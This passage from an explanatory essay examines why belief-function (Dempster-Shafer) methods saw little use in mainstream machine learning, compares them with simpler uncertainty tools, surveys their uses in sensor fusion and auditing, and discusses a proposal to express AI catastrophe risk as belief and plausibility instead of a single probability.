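*Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) points out that the rule also makes neural network training unstable, because it divides by 1 − κ, where κ is the conflict. The effect of a small change in conflict is proportional to 1/(1 − κ)². That factor is about 1.6 when κ is 0.2, but 100 when it is 0.9, and 100 million at the 0.9999 in Zadeh's example. Corrections can therefore become enormous when the outputs of a network's parts conflict strongly, as they often do during training. The paper proposes a different combination rule, allows mass only on single classes and the whole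 frame, and lets the network learn how much to discount each source.

These disputes matter less now because most of the recent networks don't combine sources. A developer can use an evidential network, a random-set network or DAPPr without taking a position on Dempster's rule.

Competing vocabularies seem to have done more lasting damage, because a newcomer who searched for one name would have missed much of the literature. The 1981 papers alone used the names Dempster-Shafer theory, evidential reasoning and plausible inference. Smets later wrote of transferable beliefs, Jürg Kohlas of hints, and Parsons and Hunter of evidence theory.

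Belief-function theorists disagree about the calculations themselves, such as whether to rescale after a conflict, and they still disagree about what the results mean. Skau and colleagues define belief in their 2025 guide as the lower bound of a probability, a reading that Smets and Denœux both rejected. Probability is widely used despite its own rival interpretations, but frequentists and Bayesians agree on how to add and multiply probabilities.

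### Nothing to train on, and easier rivals

The lack of an agreed loss function looks like a more serious obstacle. Developers train a network by minimising a single number, and no single-number loss can make honest interval forecasts strictly optimal. Training labels add to the difficulty because they never name a set of classes. Ni and colleagues say that rival methods use heuristic objectives with no rigorous link to uncertainty. Their own loss comes mostly from possibility theory, although its penalty term is also partly heuristic. Their work therefore makes the lack of a loss function a weaker explanation, but does not rule it out.

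Benchmarks that reward a single answer also give researchers little reason to use these methods. To compete on accuracy, a belief function has to be converted to a pignistic probability, which loses the information that distinguished it from an ordinary probability. Tests of whether a model can recognise unfamiliar inputs are now common, but they only require a score that ranks the inputs well, and an ordinary network's raw scores can be used for that. However, accuracy tests don't measure a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty about its weights either, and Bayesian methods still attracted far more attention. Benchmarks can therefore explain why representing ignorance earned little credit in general, but not why researchers who cared about it chose other tools.

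Deep ensembles, conformal prediction and temperature scaling were easier to add because they let developers keep the networks and training methods they already had.

The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides a trained network's raw scores by one number, chosen on held-out data so that the network's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a network gives flu, a cold and pneumonia raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives flu a probability of 0.67. Dividing the scores by 2 first reduces this to 0.51. The calculation is quick and never changes which disease ranks first. But it applies the same correction to every patient, so it can't single out a patient whose disease is not one of the three, such as whooping cough.

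Manchingal and colleagues argue that the popular alternatives have serious limits. Ensembles take a lot of computation, Bayesian results depend on a prior that somebody has to choose, and conformal prediction, in their view, mainly captures randomness instead of ignorance. The last criticism seems too strong, because conformal prediction does respond to a shortage of data. With only ten earlier patients, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so a 95% prediction set can't exclude any duration of illness.

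Mainstream machine learning seems to have made little use of these methods more because they are inconvenient than because of any defect in their mathematics. Evidential deep learning, the one descendant of belief functions that became popular in the field, requires changing only the last layer and the loss. Researchers adopted it widely even though its uncertainty often fails to measure what its name suggests, so disputed foundations alone are probably not enough to keep a method out.

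### Where people do use belief functions

Belief functions have a small but steady following outside mainstream machine learning. Shafer reports regular applications at FUSION, a conference on combining information from several sources, and at ISIPTA, a conference on imprecise probability. A society for belief functions has existed since 2010. Parsons and Hunter introduce three applications from the 1990s: retrieving documents, controlling a radio system and classifying faults in automated inspection.

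The theory suits sensor fusion, which combines readings from several instruments, because a sensor reading often rules out some possibilities but leaves several others. Skau and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory give the example of a meteorologist who wakes in a hut with a tin roof. A loud noise means rain or hail, while a quiet one suggests snow. The meteorologist can put mass on {rain, hail} without deciding how to divide it between the two. A thermometer or a look out of the window can narrow the possibilities later. Skau and colleagues recommend the theory for problems with few samples or incomplete prior knowledge, where another sensor might change the conclusion.

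Lowrance, whose job talks had introduced the theory to California, later developed a system for intelligence analysts. According to Shafer, US federal agencies eventually used it widely. Analysts chose answers from a graded scale, like those in an opinion survey, and didn't have to write down mass functions. The software discounted their judgements and combined them by Dempster's rule.

Financial auditing is another example. An auditor uses invoices, interviews and bank letters, most of which don't come from a statistical model, to judge whether the accounts are sound. Shafer, Shenoy and Raj Srivastava built expert systems for this work with funding from the foundation of the accounting firm KPMG.

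In all these cases, people have a few sources of different kinds and some idea of how reliable each one is. An image classifier, by contrast, is trained on a million labelled examples of the same kind, with no information about how reliable each one is.

### Expressing AI risk without a single probability

Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is another question with little data and many opinions. People often ask experts for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to such a catastrophe. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that this is the wrong question, because the uncertainty comes mainly from ignorance. His report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cites a study in which a group of sceptics gave a probability of 0.001 and a concerned group gave 0.25. He suspects that some of this gap comes from imprecise language rather than real disagreement.

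Lohn illustrates the problem with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star, and the plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank. Someone who had to name a probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen.

For AI risk, he proposes asking experts two more questions, one about how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and one about how strong the evidence against it is. An analyst can then record three numbers that sum to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The concerned group's 0.25 could stand for very different opinions:

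| Certain it will, certain it won't, ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's probability | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |

An expert with the first opinion claims to know a great deal and thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely, while an expert with the second has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell whether to act on the estimate or pay for more research.

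The last two columns show a weakness in the proposal. Lohn gets 0.25 for the second expert by leaving out the 0.996 assigned to ignorance and comparing only the evidence for and against catastrophe, which is in a ratio of 1 to 3. Smets's method divides the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, giving almost 0.5. Anyone who wants to convert these answers back into a probability, for example to compare the risk with the cost of preventing it, must choose a method, and the choice can double the result.

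Combining experts' opinions is also difficult. Most people who study AI risk have read the same papers, so treating their opinions as distinct evidence would produce false certainty. Lohn separates measuring how far experts agree from adding new evidence, which should reduce that danger. He assumes that experts would report lower values for certainty than for probability, but a survey would have to confirm this. Still, the two extra questions take very little effort to ask, and the answers could show whether two experts disagree about the evidence or only about how to guess without it.

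### An oversight or a sensible choice?

Manchingal and colleagues think machine learning has neglected tools it needs. They call for a "paradigm shift" towards models that represent their own ignorance, and for research funding to support it, although they don't want to abandon Bayesian methods. They point to experiments in which networks based on credal sets, intervals and random sets were more accurate than Bayesian networks and ensembles, and better at recognising unfamiliar images.

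Part of that evidence comes from their own random-set network, which had almost no advantage over an ordinary network when Ni and colleagues tested it on other datasets. A stronger point in their favour comes from statistics. Shafer notes that in Bayesian models with huge numbers of parameters, a prior that seems to express ignorance about one group of parameters may express very strong opinions about another. This problem has led some statisticians to look again at Dempster's ideas.

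The opposite view is that the field was right to prefer simpler tools, since engineers have little reason to learn a new calculus when their systems already work. Bayesians can already express ignorance with second-order distributions, and even cruder methods can work well. Saffiotti gives the example of MYCIN, which performed excellently despite the flaws in its scoring, probably because it usually needed only a few rules to reach a conclusion.

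For image classifiers with plenty of data, I think the second verdict is more accurate. Simpler tools were available and worked with existing networks, and the alternatives have yet to show a consistent advantage. The case that the field overlooked something is stronger where evidence comes from a few sources that support sets of answers. Manchingal and colleagues' main experiments don't test that situation, because they use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where every training image has exactly one label. A fairer test of their view would use a few unreliable sensors or witnesses, and compare belief functions with a Bayesian model given the same information about each source's reliability.
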